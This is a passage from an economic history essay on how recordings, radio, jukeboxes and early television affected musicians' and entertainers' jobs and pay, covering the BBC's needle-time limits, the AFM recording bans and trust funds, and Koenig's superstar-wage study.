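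### How many jobs radio provided

In 1949 the United States had more than 2,100 licensed AM stations, and 501 of them employed musicians all year round. Those stations provided 2,450 steady jobs and paid the musicians $10.75 million, or about $84 a week each. About 3,700 other musicians played single engagements on sponsored programmes and earned an average of about $1,440 from them that year. Radio employment fell further after 1949, except among the networks' own staff players. In 1951 the networks granted a 15 per cent pay rise but refused to hire more staff or play fewer records.

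The 1949 figure is about three times Weber's 800, but the number of stations had grown even faster, so steady jobs per station fell from about 1.3 to just under 1.2. Leiter also reports that staff numbers declined after 1940, so the growth would have come during the quota years. The quotas probably explain part of that growth, but the extra $2 million was too little to pay for 1,650 more players at these wages, and Weber's starting figure was probably too low.

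People disagreed about whether records on the radio displaced musicians. During the AFM's 1942 recording ban, a panel of the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes, concluded that broadcasting had not displaced live music. The panel had a reasonable case if displacement means losing a job that somebody held. Most small stations had never employed a band, and radio as a whole had given musicians work that did not exist in 1920.

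The union was complaining about the work that stations could have offered musicians but didn't. An FCC survey in 1942 found that programmes with music took up 76 per cent of airtime on standard stations, and that more than 55 per cent of those programmes used recordings. On independent stations the share was over 80 per cent. Some of these stations could clearly have afforded musicians. WNEW in New York, for example, took in more than $1 million a year but provided very little work for them. Others would probably have broadcast less music, or closed, if they couldn't use records. Nobody established how many stations fell into each group, so the number of jobs that records prevented is unknown.

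Jukeboxes and wired music replaced players more directly, because cafés and hotels had previously employed live musicians. By the early 1950s the United States had more than half a million jukeboxes. Leiter infers that they had eliminated hundreds of musicians' jobs, including those of many two- and three-piece bands in small towns. Even 1,000 lost jobs would be one for every 500 machines. That ratio is plausible because many jukeboxes stood in places too small to have hired a band, but Leiter had no count of the bands.

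The law made a jukebox cheaper to run than a band. In 1909, Congress exempted coin-operated machines from songwriters' performance fees, which a bar that hired a band had to pay. At the time, customers listened to the machines one or two at a time through earphones, but the exemption remained after the machines became loud enough to fill a room. A 20 per cent federal tax on prices at places with live music increased the difference in cost.

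Wired music sent one performance down a line to many premises. In 1931 the Wired Music Company piped a three-piece non-union band from a New York hotel to more than 50 other hotels and restaurants. Muzak, founded in 1934, used specially made recordings instead. In 1938 it promised the union's New York branch not to supply any establishment where its service would replace live players. The branch was afraid to enforce the promise fully, because Muzak could have switched to ordinary records, which the union did not control. Some hotel and restaurant ensembles lost their work despite the contract.

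### Needle time at the BBC

The BBC had no legal competitor in British radio until 1973, and after the Cawardine ruling it needed PPL's licence to broadcast records. For an annual fee, PPL sold it a fixed number of hours a week, which became known as needle time. The record companies themselves wanted a limit because they feared that people would not buy records they could hear free. The figures below come from the BBC files that Cloonan compiled. The fees also covered television, overseas and regional services, which had separate allowances.

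| Agreement | Hours of records a week on the main radio services | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 14 per station | £20,000 |
| 1941 | 21 per station | £40,000 |
| 1947 | 30, then 26, then 22 | £65,000 |
| 1952 | 22 | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.12 million |
| 1984–85 | 162 | £5 million |

The Musicians' Union brought about the cuts of the late 1940s. It was not a party to these contracts, but its members played on the companies' records and in the BBC's orchestras, so it could disrupt both recording and broadcasting. In 1946 it reached its own agreement with PPL, in which PPL promised to reduce the hours of records the BBC could play and to put conditions in its other licences to protect live players' jobs.

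Since 1934, PPL had voluntarily paid performers 20 per cent of its net income. Under the same agreement, it now paid 20 per cent to featured artists, the ones named on the label, and a further 12.5 per cent to the union on behalf of unnamed session players. The companies kept the remaining 67.5 per cent. The union did not divide its share among the session players, partly because companies kept poor records of who had played on which recordings. It spent the money on concerts and on a campaign to "Keep Music Live". PPL barred it from using the money for strikes against PPL's members. These payments ran from 1947 to 1988.

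When the BBC wanted to play more records, the union asked for jobs in return. In 1964 the union accepted 47 extra hours of records a week, and the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra of about 65 young players, which lasted from 1966 to 1977. A 1978 deal allowed BBC local radio to play more records in exchange for guaranteed work for musicians. Commercial stations, which opened in 1973, could play records for half their airtime. They initially paid PPL 3 per cent of their net advertising revenue and had to spend at least 3 per cent of their advertising receipts on live music. This spending requirement was close to the American quota of 1938, but it was backed by a licence.

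The cap mattered most during a strike. In 1980 the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras, and its musicians walked out. An American station could have filled the airtime with records, but PPL told the BBC that it would not allow any extra hours of them. The BBC eventually kept three of the five orchestras. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the cap, but the AFM never had similar leverage over the independent stations.

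Needle time ended on competition grounds, as the American quotas had. In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the British competition authority, found it anti-competitive, and the government agreed to abolish it. PPL could still charge broadcasters for playing records but could no longer limit how many hours they played them. The commission also ended the licence conditions that had required large dance venues to employ live musicians.

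### Whose jobs the cap protected

No one measured how many jobs needle time saved. Former union officials told Cloonan that it raised musicians' earnings and that each increase in the hours allowed for records destroyed work, but they had spent years defending the system. The bargains are better evidence, since the training orchestra, the guaranteed spending and a good deal of session work in London all came from the BBC's need for hours it could not otherwise get. The case that needle time saved jobs is weaker before the mid-1960s, because BBC officials believed radio music should be live where possible and would have employed many of the same players without a cap.

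The cap mainly benefited orchestral and session players, and much of the burden fell on listeners who wanted pop records. From 1964 unlicensed stations on ships, beginning with Radio Caroline, ignored the cap and played pop around the clock. Parliament outlawed them in 1967, and the BBC launched Radio 1 as a replacement with seven extra hours of records a week, or one a day. Even if Radio 1 had taken all 82 weekly hours of records allowed to BBC radio in 1968, it could have played records for less than 12 hours a day. It filled the remaining time with disc jockeys' chatter and house orchestras playing cover versions of the hits.

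Newer pop musicians had a different complaint, because radio play gave them publicity. By the 1970s record companies were telling the BBC that they usually could not make a hit without its national stations. Limiting records therefore limited new acts' chances of finding an audience, and it probably hurt unknown bands more than stars. But the cap, which was designed mainly for other people's benefit, also brought some pop musicians a fee and an audience. Because it had limited hours for records, the BBC paid bands to record new performances in its own studios. Cloonan's *Getting the Needle* suggests that the Beatles' BBC recordings and the sessions for John Peel's programmes might never have existed without the cap.

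### American radio royalties in 2026

Congress never fully provided the remedy that Hand left to it. AM and FM stations still pay songwriters but owe nothing to the performers on a record. A 1995 law created a performance right for digital transmissions only, so a station pays for a recording when it streams it online but not when it plays the same recording on FM (Polora's *Do radio stations in the US pay the singers* (2026)).

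The American Music Fairness Act would close that gap. Oxenford (2025), a broadcasting lawyer, explains that stations would pay a new royalty to performers and record labels on top of what they already pay songwriters. *Active Legislation*, a page campaigning for the bill, says the smallest stations would owe as little as $10 a year and that American artists lose more than $200 million a year abroad. Broadcasters reply that airplay promotes records, an argument that a member of Congress summarised impatiently at a U.S. House hearing. BBC managers made the same argument in the 1970s, when one complained that the BBC was paying record companies while helping to sell their goods. The BBC had to keep paying because PPL owned the broadcasting rights.

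The bill has made little progress. In July 2026 it had about a dozen co-sponsors, against 370 for a bill requiring AM radios in new cars, and the broadcasters' association reported no movement in talks over royalties (ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026)). The House passed the car-radio bill in September (Coats's *Radio Celebrates as House Passes AM For Every Vehicle Act* (2026)). An earlier royalty bill cleared a Senate committee in 2009 but never reached the floor. The Trichordist's *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026) supports the new royalty bill and suggests it might still be included in a year-end package. Even if the bill passed, the money would go to the artists and labels whose records the stations play, not to the local musicians whom stations might once have hired to meet their quotas.

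## The American recording bans and the royalty fund

In the 1940s the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) won a fee from record companies on each disc they sold, meant for players who lost work because of records. The union spent the money on live work for its members, many of whom had never made a record. The AFM twice ordered its members to stop recording, for 27 months from August 1942 to win the fee and for most of 1948 to keep it. The musicians who did make records later rebelled, and in 1961 they won half the money.

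### Why musicians could refuse

Petrillo argued that musicians, unlike other workers who had lost their jobs to machines, helped make what replaced them. "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator. The coachman didn't build the automobile," he said, in a remark that Mars (2016), a union lawyer, quotes in *The Silence Was Deafening*. Because nobody else could play on records, musicians could stop new ones from appearing by refusing to record, whereas coachmen could not keep cars off the road by refusing to work.

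The union gave a similar answer to critics who compared its fund with the one John L. Lewis had won for coal miners. It said that coal burns only once, so mining it does not reduce the need for miners, whereas a record can go on replacing live players for years after the session.

The weak point in this argument is that the musicians who made recordings were usually not the ones who lost work to them. Most of the dismissed pit players had no recording work to refuse, and the few hundred studio players who did were earning well from it. Petrillo's plan therefore depended on a union strong enough to make the recording musicians give up income for the others.

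He spent his first two years as president building that strength. In 1940 the AFM told RCA Victor to stop recording the Boston Symphony, the last major non-union orchestra, or lose the right to hire union players. RCA Victor dropped the orchestra, which joined the union in 1942. Petrillo also brought in the solo instrumentalists, who had belonged to a separate guild. The union could then enforce a recording ban through its control of live work. A musician who defied a ban risked expulsion, and an expelled musician could not play in the unionised halls, hotels and theatres where most professionals earned most of their money.

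### The ban of 1942 to 1944

Late in June 1942 the AFM told recording companies that its members would stop recording on 1 August. Elmer Davis, who ran the government's Office of War Information, asked Petrillo to withdraw the order as a patriotic duty. Petrillo replied that members would still record for the armed services, according to NAB Reports (1943), a broadcasters' publication, but he kept the ban. At the end of the summer a Gallup poll found that 73 per cent of people favoured government legal action to stop him and 12 per cent opposed it. The Justice Department had already sued under antitrust law. The courts held that the ban was a labour dispute and refused to forbid it.

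For six months the union refused to negotiate. In February 1943 it proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies answered that they owed nothing to musicians they had never employed, so each side had to judge how long it could wait.

Waiting did the companies little harm at first. They had held marathon recording sessions in May, June and July, as DownBeat (2024) describes, and they released this stock gradually. They also searched their old catalogues for possible hits, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. The war limited how many discs they could press, because the government rationed shellac, which made up about a fifth of a record and came only from India. For much of the first year, the companies would therefore have had trouble pressing new recordings in quantity even without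 the ban.

They also looked for ways around the union. Singers recorded with vocal groups instead of bands until Petrillo warned the leading singers that the union would remember it. They then agreed to stop using voices to imitate instruments. The union's rules didn't cover harmonicas and ocarinas, but records of them sold poorly. A few musicians made "bootleg" records under invented names. Other records came from Mexico and Cuba. Britain might have been the most useful source, but the British Musicians' Union blocked exports.

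The ban hurt leading symphony orchestras, which depended on recording income, even though the AFM admitted that symphony records did not displace live players. The orchestras asked Petrillo to lift the ban. Most recording musicians, however, could still work in concert halls, dance halls and radio studios, and Leiter found that they complained very little.

Decca broke the deadlock by signing in September 1943. Mars says its stockpile was too small for it to hold out. It also had no radio network to protect, whereas Columbia belonged to CBS and RCA Victor to NBC, and both feared that a fee on records would lead to demands for a similar fee on broadcasting. Most of the smaller companies signed on similar terms. The government then raised the shellac quotas, so companies that could record new songs could also press them in large numbers. Decca was soon recording almost every new tune. The violinist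 Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded exclusively for RCA Victor, left to sign with Decca, and other stars seemed likely to follow.

The record companies might have outlasted the union if they had all held out. But once one of them settled, the others were losing sales and artists to it, and their stock of old master recordings could not prevent that.

In June 1944 the government tried again to end the dispute. The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work but also told the companies to negotiate over contributions to a fund, overruling its own panel, which had opposed any royalty. The union rejected the order. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo in October to comply, but he refused because better terms for Columbia and RCA Victor would have penalised the companies that had already signed. Both companies gave in that November. Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that RCA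 Victor began recording the day after signing. Under the new contracts, if the union struck against either company, that company's artists could record for any company not in the dispute, which made another long refusal riskier.

Mars argues that the ban had a lasting effect on taste by hastening the decline of the big bands and the rise of singers such as Frank Sinatra. Singers did have the recording studios largely to themselves for months. But bands also faced wartime conditions and a federal tax on places with live music, which makes the argument less convincing.

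### What the fund collected and paid for

The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc, about 0.7 per cent of the price, to five cents on a two-dollar disc, or 2.5 per cent, and stayed at that percentage for more expensive discs. Companies that leased transcriptions to radio stations for repeated use paid 3 per cent of the revenue from those leases. About 600 companies eventually signed, and most of the contracts capped administrative costs at 5 per cent of the money collected.

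Petrillo's main target had been the radio stations. He had offered to let companies go on making records for home use only, but after the Whiteman ruling nobody could enforce such a limit. The fee was a poor substitute because it was the same whoever bought the record, although a record in a jukebox or radio studio was much more likely to replace a band. Homes bought about 80 per cent of records, jukeboxes 19 per cent and radio stations 1 per cent. Record prices did not rise, so the stations paid none of the fee.

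Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi* puts the fund's receipts at $1,756,435 in 1946 and about $2 million in 1947. The companies paid in more than $4.5 million in total, and the union spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950. The money paid for nearly 19,000 free performances in veterans' hospitals, schools and other institutions. These performances involved more than 450,000 single engagements, counting each musician at each performance separately. Mars reports that the fund paid 45,000 musicians. If both figures are right, each musician played an average of about ten times in three years.

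The averages show how thinly the money was spread:

- $4.5 million ÷ 450,000 engagements = $10 an engagement, about a quarter of the $41.25 that a player earned for a three-hour recording session from October 1946.
- $4.5 million ÷ 3 years = $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for about 340 full-time jobs at the $84 a week that radio staff musicians earned in 1949.

Theatres alone employed about 18,000 fewer musicians in 1950 than in 1926, so the fund replaced the equivalent of roughly one lost theatre job in fifty. Paying all 18,000 musicians $84 a week would have cost about $79 million a year, some 39 times the fund's 1947 receipts. If sales had stayed the same, raising that much would have required a fee of about ten cents on a 35-cent disc and nearly two dollars on a two-dollar one. No record company could have paid that and stayed in business. The American Federation of Musicians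 describes the fund as the largest single employer of live musicians in the world when payments began. That may well be true, but it reflects the small size of most employers of musicians more than the amount of work the fund provided.

The union divided the money by membership. In the first allocation, each local branch received $10.43 for every member in good standing. The three largest branches received that sum for their first 5,000 members and only $2 for each additional member, so a branch with 15,000 members would have received an average of $4.81 per member. The branches then chose who played. Some members complained of favouritism and said the branches did not always hire unemployed players.

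### The Taft-Hartley Act and the second ban

Critics feared that other unions would demand similar royalties. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, a general labour law that required employers and unions to share control equally of any union welfare fund that employers paid into. Such a fund could benefit only the employees of the contributing companies and their families. The AFM's fund met neither condition, because the union alone controlled it and most of its beneficiaries had never worked for a record company. If the AFM had simply accepted the rule on beneficiaries, the money might have gone to the recording musicians, who needed it least.

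The first contracts ran out at the end of 1947. International Musician (1947) printed the union's notice that it would not renew them, and recording stopped again on 1 January 1948. The companies may not have been the main obstacle this time. Leiter reports that their spokesmen told Congress in January 1948 that they favoured continuing the royalty but that the new law prevented it. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), however, blames the companies in its own history for refusing to look for a legal way to continue.

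The second ban put less pressure on the big companies than the first had. They had stockpiled enough master recordings to last for years, and Leiter judged that they would have lost money if the ban had ended at once. They lacked only new popular songs. Imports and bootleg records increased, and some in the industry talked of offering musicians long-term contracts to offset the risk of expulsion from the union. Congress was also threatening further legislation, and by September Petrillo was willing to negotiate.

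The solution was to change who ran the fund and whom it officially served. Under the agreements of December 1948, the companies paid between 1 and 2.5 per cent of a record's retail price to an independent trustee, who had to spend the money on free public performances. The companies appointed the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor was to choose his successors. Because the fund now existed to benefit the public, the rule limiting benefits to the companies' own employees apparently did not apply. Non-union musicians could also take part. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer agreed that the arrangement was legal. In practice, Rosenbaum modelled the new fund on the old one, and the union's branches still received allocations.

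This fund, the Music Performance Trust Fund, still operates. A formula based on physical sales, streaming and some licensing determines its income. Its *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025) shows that it received $5.63 million from record companies that year and that grants had doubled in two years. According to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), it helped to pay for 4,728 performances in the year to April 2025, compared with an average of about 6,300 a year between 1947 and 1950. More than a quarter of the 4,728 were in centres for older people, and a third were jazz. The fund estimates its total audience at nearly two million.

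The fund spent $5.82 million, of which $4.57 million went to grants. That one year of grants is about as much as the first fund ever collected, but after more than 75 years of inflation the money buys far less music. Three companies supply 97 per cent of the industry's contribution, so the fund depends heavily on a few contracts.

### The recording musicians' revolt

In the early 1950s Petrillo extended the royalty to television. Producers who wanted AFM members to record music for a filmed series had to pay 5 per cent into the trust fund. Leiter describes this as a share of the income from leasing the films, while Burlingame (1997), in *For the Record*, describes it as a share of the show's budget. The recording musicians' own association published Burlingame's book, which takes their side throughout, but it contains the fullest account of how the charge affected their work. On a half-hour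 show with a budget of $50,000, the producer owed $2,500 before hiring any musicians, and owed it again for each repeat. At the basic rate for making records, $2,500 would have paid 60 players for a three-hour session.

The charge was intended to help musicians displaced by recordings, but it encouraged producers to replace American musicians with foreign recordings. Most producers bought libraries of music recorded in England, Germany or Mexico, which they could use repeatedly without paying American musicians or the fund. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed television shows used such music.

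Other decisions took money directly from the recording musicians. In 1954 they won a 10 per cent rise on the session rate of $41.25, their first in eight years. The union had the whole increase paid into the fund. In June 1955 it did the same with a $25 payment that each film musician had received when a studio sold a film to television. By one estimate, Los Angeles musicians lost $2.5 million in nine months.

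Meanwhile the fund was paying small sums to large numbers of people. A 1956 Reader's Digest article, also cited in *Another Take on James Petrillo* (Berliner, 2016), reported that $2,080,000 had reached 179,000 beneficiaries in one year, an average of $11.60 each. Many of them earned their living as dentists, shopkeepers or machinists. Burlingame and Berliner both repeat the charge that Petrillo used the money as patronage, to keep the votes of hundreds of small branches at union conventions. The allocation system would have had that effect whether he intended it or not, because small branches received more per member than big ones and together could outvote New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

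Petrillo dismissed the protesters as "$800-a-week Communist fiddle players". At the basic session rate for records, a violinist would have needed 19 sessions a week to earn that much. The best-paid studio players may have come close on higher rates, but it was hardly a typical wage.

On 27 February 1956 about 2,800 members of the Los Angeles branch met at the Hollywood Palladium, removed its president and put the trumpeter Cecil Read in his place. The AFM expelled Read and some of his supporters. They raised money by passing an envelope round at recording sessions, and filed four lawsuits claiming more than $15 million. Judge Doran describes one in which William Atkinson and others sued on behalf of all the film companies' musicians, arrangers and copyists. The suits stopped some payments into the fund and eventually produced settlements of about $3.5 million.

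In 1958 the AFM called a strike against the film studios, and Read's group left to form a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. Petrillo announced his retirement in May, and in July the studio musicians voted by 580 to 484 for the Guild to represent them. Although recording musicians ran the Guild, it could protect some of their work only by giving up other parts of it. It gave up the 5 per cent charge in return for a very low minimum of one recording session for every 13 episodes of a television series. The contract also allowed the studios to dismiss their permanent orchestras, which had employed about 300 people together with arrangers and librarians.

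Within two years American musicians were again recording the music for most filmed series. Dropping the charge probably helped, as did the success of Henry Mancini's music for *Peter Gunn* and a separate AFM agreement with the producer Revue that guaranteed $2 million in wages. The AFM won back the right to represent studio musicians in September 1960, by 473 votes to 408, after adopting many of the Guild's ideas. Its next contract required six sessions for every 13 one-hour episodes.

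Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, settled with the Guild in a letter of September 1961. Half of the record companies' payments to the trust fund would go to the musicians who had made the records, through what became the Special Payments Fund. Musicians would vote on the contracts they worked under, and the expelled members could return. The Guild then dissolved. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2017) still included both funds.

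### Paying the copied or paying the displaced

The recording musicians had a good claim to the money. A company that goes on selling a performance is earning from the work of particular people, who can usually be identified. They also made most of the sacrifices that won the royalty. Berliner points out that the two bans kept them out of the studios for about a third of the 1940s. A payment of $11.60 could not support a displaced musician, but the same total, divided among the far fewer people who had played on the records, could make a real difference to them.

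Paying only the people on the records has the serious drawback of giving the most to those whom recording has already helped. The AFM did not dispute that its recording members earned good money. The players who had lost their jobs had no work to withhold from the record companies, so they would get money only if the recording musicians bargained for them. The recording musicians, in turn, depended on other musicians to win the royalty. Threats of expulsion worked because other union members controlled the live jobs, and support from musicians abroad kept out some of the imports.

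Television work went to foreign orchestras because the 5 per cent charge was too high and producers could avoid it by recording abroad. The charge would have cost them the same whoever received the money. But who receives the money does affect what a union will bargain for. Studio players could see their sessions disappearing and were willing to give up the charge in return for work. Members elsewhere stood to lose a few dollars a year if the sessions went abroad, so they had little reason to compromise.

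A separate fund now pays out much more to performers on recordings. It collects royalties for session musicians and backing singers when satellite radio and some online services play their recordings. Its payout in 2021, reported in *AFM SAG-AFTRA Fund Makes Record-Breaking Distribution of $70 Million* (Hollabaugh, 2021), was about 15 times what the trust fund spent on grants in 2024–25. No comparable source of money has appeared for players whom recordings displaced.

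Paying displaced musicians also requires a way to identify them, which the AFM never had. Its best-known figures came out of a congressional inquiry in 1947. Of its 216,000 members, about 32,400 lived entirely by music, about twice as many earned part of their living outside it, and more than 86,000 had stopped playing. These figures don't show how many of the 85 per cent who did not live entirely by music had lost full-time careers because of recordings.

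These numbers don't show how many musicians recordings displaced. Leiter calls them estimates and notes that nobody had made an accurate study of how much members worked. The first figure is exactly 15 per cent of the membership, which suggests that somebody took a round percentage of the total instead of counting. The union admitted almost anyone who claimed to be a musician, and many members had always played for extra money alongside another trade. Some of those who had stopped playing had developed other interests. Petrillo told Congress that any part-time player who wanted full-time work should count as unemployed, which would include people who had never had a full-time job to lose. Measuring displacement would require at least a similar estimate from before sound film, and the union had none.

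## Local television and the incomes of entertainers

The spread of American television is better evidence of displacement than the AFM's membership figures. Television reached some cities years before others, and the census recorded entertainers' wages before and after it arrived, so economists can compare places that had a station with places that did not. Where stations opened, more entertainers earned the highest incomes, fewer earned middle incomes, and the trade as a whole shrank.

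### Marshall and Rosen on reach

The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, asked why people of extraordinary ability were earning more than ever while those of moderate ability were falling behind. He argued that the rich had more money to spend on the best, and that better communications let a successful businessman run operations over a much wider area. Singers gained only from the first, because a human voice carries only so far. Mrs Billington was said to have earned £10,000 in one season at the start of the nineteenth century. Marshall doubted that later singers would surpass her income by nearly as much as business leaders had surpassed their predecessors' fortunes.

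Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" explained what happens when that limit disappears. Rosen argued that a few people will take a very large share of a market's income if two conditions hold:

- One performer can serve many people at little extra cost.
- A worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one.

Neither condition is enough alone. Patients may care a great deal about having the best surgeon, but that surgeon can operate on only one of them at a time, so other surgeons still find work. A weather bulletin can reach millions, but the station has no reason to pay more than the usual wage if any competent announcer can read it equally well. Rosen illustrated the second condition by saying that a series of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance", as quoted by the Minneapolis Fed.

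### From audiences to wages

Rosen's theory is hard to test directly because nobody has a scale for measuring talent. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoids the problem by working out how the spread of wages should change when performers can reach more people. In the model, theatres differ in size and each hires one performer. A theatre's revenue is

revenue = π × (*s* × *t*)^(1/φ)

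where *s* is the size of the theatre, *t* is the performer's talent and π is the price of entertainment. The last symbol, φ, sets how quickly the returns fall off as shows get bigger. If φ is 2, a theatre twice the size earns 41 per cent more with the same performer. If φ is 1.5, it earns 59 per cent more. Koenig represents television as a fall in φ.

The best performers end up in the biggest theatres, because talent is worth more in front of a larger audience. Suppose φ is 1 and π is $1, two performers have talents of 3 and 2, and two theatres have sizes of 1,000 and 100. Putting the better performer in the larger theatre brings in $3,000 + $200 = $3,200, while the reverse brings in $2,300. The larger theatre can therefore outbid the smaller one for the better performer.

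In the same example, the better performer adds $1,000 to the larger theatre's revenue but only $100 to the smaller one's. When many theatres of similar size compete, each has to pay a slightly better performer the extra revenue he or she would bring in. A small difference in talent therefore leads to a large difference in pay at the top, where audiences are largest.

To get from individual wages to the whole distribution, Koenig assumes that both talent and theatre size follow a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare. The share of performers who earn more than a wage *w* is then

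*p* = (*b* ÷ *w*)^ξ, with *b* = πβ ÷ (α + β) and ξ = φ ÷ (α + β)

Here α measures how unequal the theatres are in size and β how unequal the performers are in talent. The base wage *b* is the lowest in the market. The tail exponent ξ controls how quickly the number of performers falls as the wage rises, so a lower exponent means more people with very high pay. Television lowers φ, which lowers ξ.

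Suppose 100,000 performers work in a market where the base wage is $40 a week, and television lowers the tail exponent from 2 to 1.5. In the last column, the price of entertainment also halves, which halves the base wage.

| Number earning more than (invented figures) | Before: exponent 2, base $40 | After: exponent 1.5, base $40 | After: exponent 1.5, base $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 a week | 25,000 | 35,355 | 12,500 |
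| $160 | 6,250 | 12,500 | 4,419 |
| $320 | 1,563 | 4,419 | 1,563 |
| $400, ten times the original base | 1,000 | 3,162 | 1,118 |
| $4,000 | 10 | 100 | 35 |

If the price stays the same, the share earning ten times the base wage rises from 1 per cent to 3.2 per cent. Everyone above the base wage gains, but the top earners gain far more. The number earning more than $80 grows by 40 per cent, while the number earning more than $4,000 grows tenfold.

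The price is unlikely to stay the same, because stars who can serve more people take customers from everyone else. If the price halves, half of the performers who earned more than $80 drop below that level, but the number earning more than $4,000 rises to three and a half times what it was. The lowest wage is then $20. If every performer could earn $25 in another job, about 28 per cent of them would be better off leaving.

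How far the price falls depends on demand, so the model predicts fewer middle-income jobs only when replacement outweighs expansion. Koenig's data can show whether it did.

### Why early television suits a test

The first American stations had to make most of their own programmes because the country had few links for sending pictures from one station to another, as Koenig explains in a longer draft of the paper, from February 2021. A station could post filmed programmes to others, but the picture was poor. Federal rules also required a station to have its main studio in the community it served. By the 1950 census, 62 stations were operating, in about one in twenty of the country's local labour markets.

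Koenig writes in a blog post, *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (2020), that for a local entertainer, the opening of a television station was like the construction of a giant theatre that could hold the whole population. The largest live venues in a typical area held 1,165 people, whereas the median station could reach about 75,000 households.

Simply comparing cities with and without television could mislead, because stations went to bigger places first and entertainers there might have done well anyway. But the FCC, the broadcasting regulator, ranked places by characteristics such as population and distance from the nearest antenna, so a sudden boom in a city's nightlife would not have gotten it a station sooner.

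A pause in television licensing provided a further check. In 1948 the FCC discovered an error in the model it used to keep stations from interfering with each other, and it stopped issuing licences while engineers reviewed the problem. It expected the review to take a year, but licensing did not resume until 1952. Several cities that had been next in line were still waiting at the time of the 1950 census.

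Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each a city or town and the area its workers commute from. He used the censuses from 1940 to 1970 to follow actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that gained a station with the change elsewhere. If the share of entertainers with very high pay rose from 4 to 9 per cent in places that gained a station and from 4 to 5 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of television would be 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effects of permanent differences between places and of changes that affected the whole country.

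The method fails if something else raised entertainers' pay in the same cities at the same time. Koenig therefore ran a placebo test, treating the cities with blocked licences as if their stations had opened. If the FCC had been choosing places where entertainers were about to prosper, pay should have risen in the blocked cities too, but it did not. Doctors, engineers, managers and other well-paid professionals in the cities with television saw no gain either, which makes a general local boom an unlikely explanation.

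### Stars, middling performers and lost jobs

Koenig measured entertainers' pay by where it fell among the wages of all American workers. Each extra local station had these effects during the live period:

| Place in the national wage distribution | Effect on the number of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | About doubled, from 4 to 8 per cent of entertainers |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change |
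| 90th to 95th percentile | A smaller rise |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fewer |
| Bottom quarter | More |

The percentages use a fixed number of entertainers as their base, so job losses alone cannot raise the top group's share. If the base were instead the number still working, and 13 of 100 entertainers left the trade, a top group of 4 would rise from 4 to 4.6 per cent of the total without anyone receiving a pay rise.

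Employment fell over a wider area than the one where stars gained, because a station's signal reached towns that had no studio. In places that could receive television, the number of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent, with a wide margin of error of about 1 to 22 per cent. When Koenig adjusts for local demographics, the estimate drops to about 11 per cent and the range just includes zero, though adding the 1930 census brings the estimate back to 13 per cent. The placebo test is also less convincing for jobs than for top pay. It shows no significant change in areas that blocked stations would have served, but it is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10 per cent. The evidence that television reduced entertainers' employment is good, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

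Spending at more than 4,000 county fairs helps to explain the job losses. In a longer draft, Koenig finds that an additional television channel reduced fair attendance and spending by about 5 per cent, again with a wide margin of error. Grandstand shows, which resembled what people could watch at home, lost much more, while sales of sweets and fairground rides held up. People still went out, but they spent less on the kind of entertainment that television had made cheap.

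Top entertainers' pay rose substantially in cities with several television stations but hardly at all in cities with only one. This was also true of single-station cities where the licence freeze had delayed a second station. The comparisons rest on few cities and the estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the model, in which a performer's pay depends on offers from rival employers. Under this model, a station without competitors could enlarge a performer's audience many times and keep most of the proceeds.

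Even with competition, stars did not receive all the new money. Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20 per cent with each station, while the revenue of the biggest shows roughly doubled. In a longer draft, Koenig estimates that top pay rises by 0.22 per cent when revenue rises by 1 per cent. Koenig also describes this as 22 cents of each extra dollar, but that is a different claim, because the estimate compares percentage changes.

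The same draft attributes about two-thirds of the growth in top entertainers' pay between 1939 and 2010 to larger audiences, but its own figures support a much smaller share. It estimates that a 1 per cent larger audience raises top pay by 0.17 per cent. Audiences for the biggest shows grew about 200 times, which should have raised top pay to about two and a half times its old level (200^0.17 = 2.5), but top pay rose about fifty times. The draft gets a 34-fold increase by multiplying 200 by 0.17, which is wrong because percentage effects compound. The December 2021 version omits the calculation. Local television is strong evidence that larger audiences raise top pay, but the estimated effect is too small to explain most of what stars have gained since.

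### Talent or popularity

In Rosen's theory, stars earn more because they are better. Adler argues instead, in *Stardom and Talent*, that many artists are good enough to be stars. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the work, and they want to follow the same artists as everyone else. Popular artists therefore attract more fans, and somebody of ordinary talent could become a star by getting an early lead.

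Koenig traced the backgrounds of television stars by taking a 1949 list of about 100 leading names and finding 59 of them in the 1940 census. About 60 per cent were already in the top tenth of earners, after adjusting for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5 per cent were in the bottom tenth. Stations were mostly hiring people who had already succeeded on stage or in radio. In 1949 *Variety*, the entertainment trade paper, carried complaints that television was poaching talent instead of developing its own.

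This evidence supports Koenig's assumption that television increased the rewards for existing stars, but it does not show whether Rosen's or Adler's theory is correct. High pay in 1939 could reflect either talent or an existing following. A larger audience makes the leading performers richer under both theories, but the theories differ on whether audiences would have been much worse off with other performers.

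### Videotape and the end of local stardom

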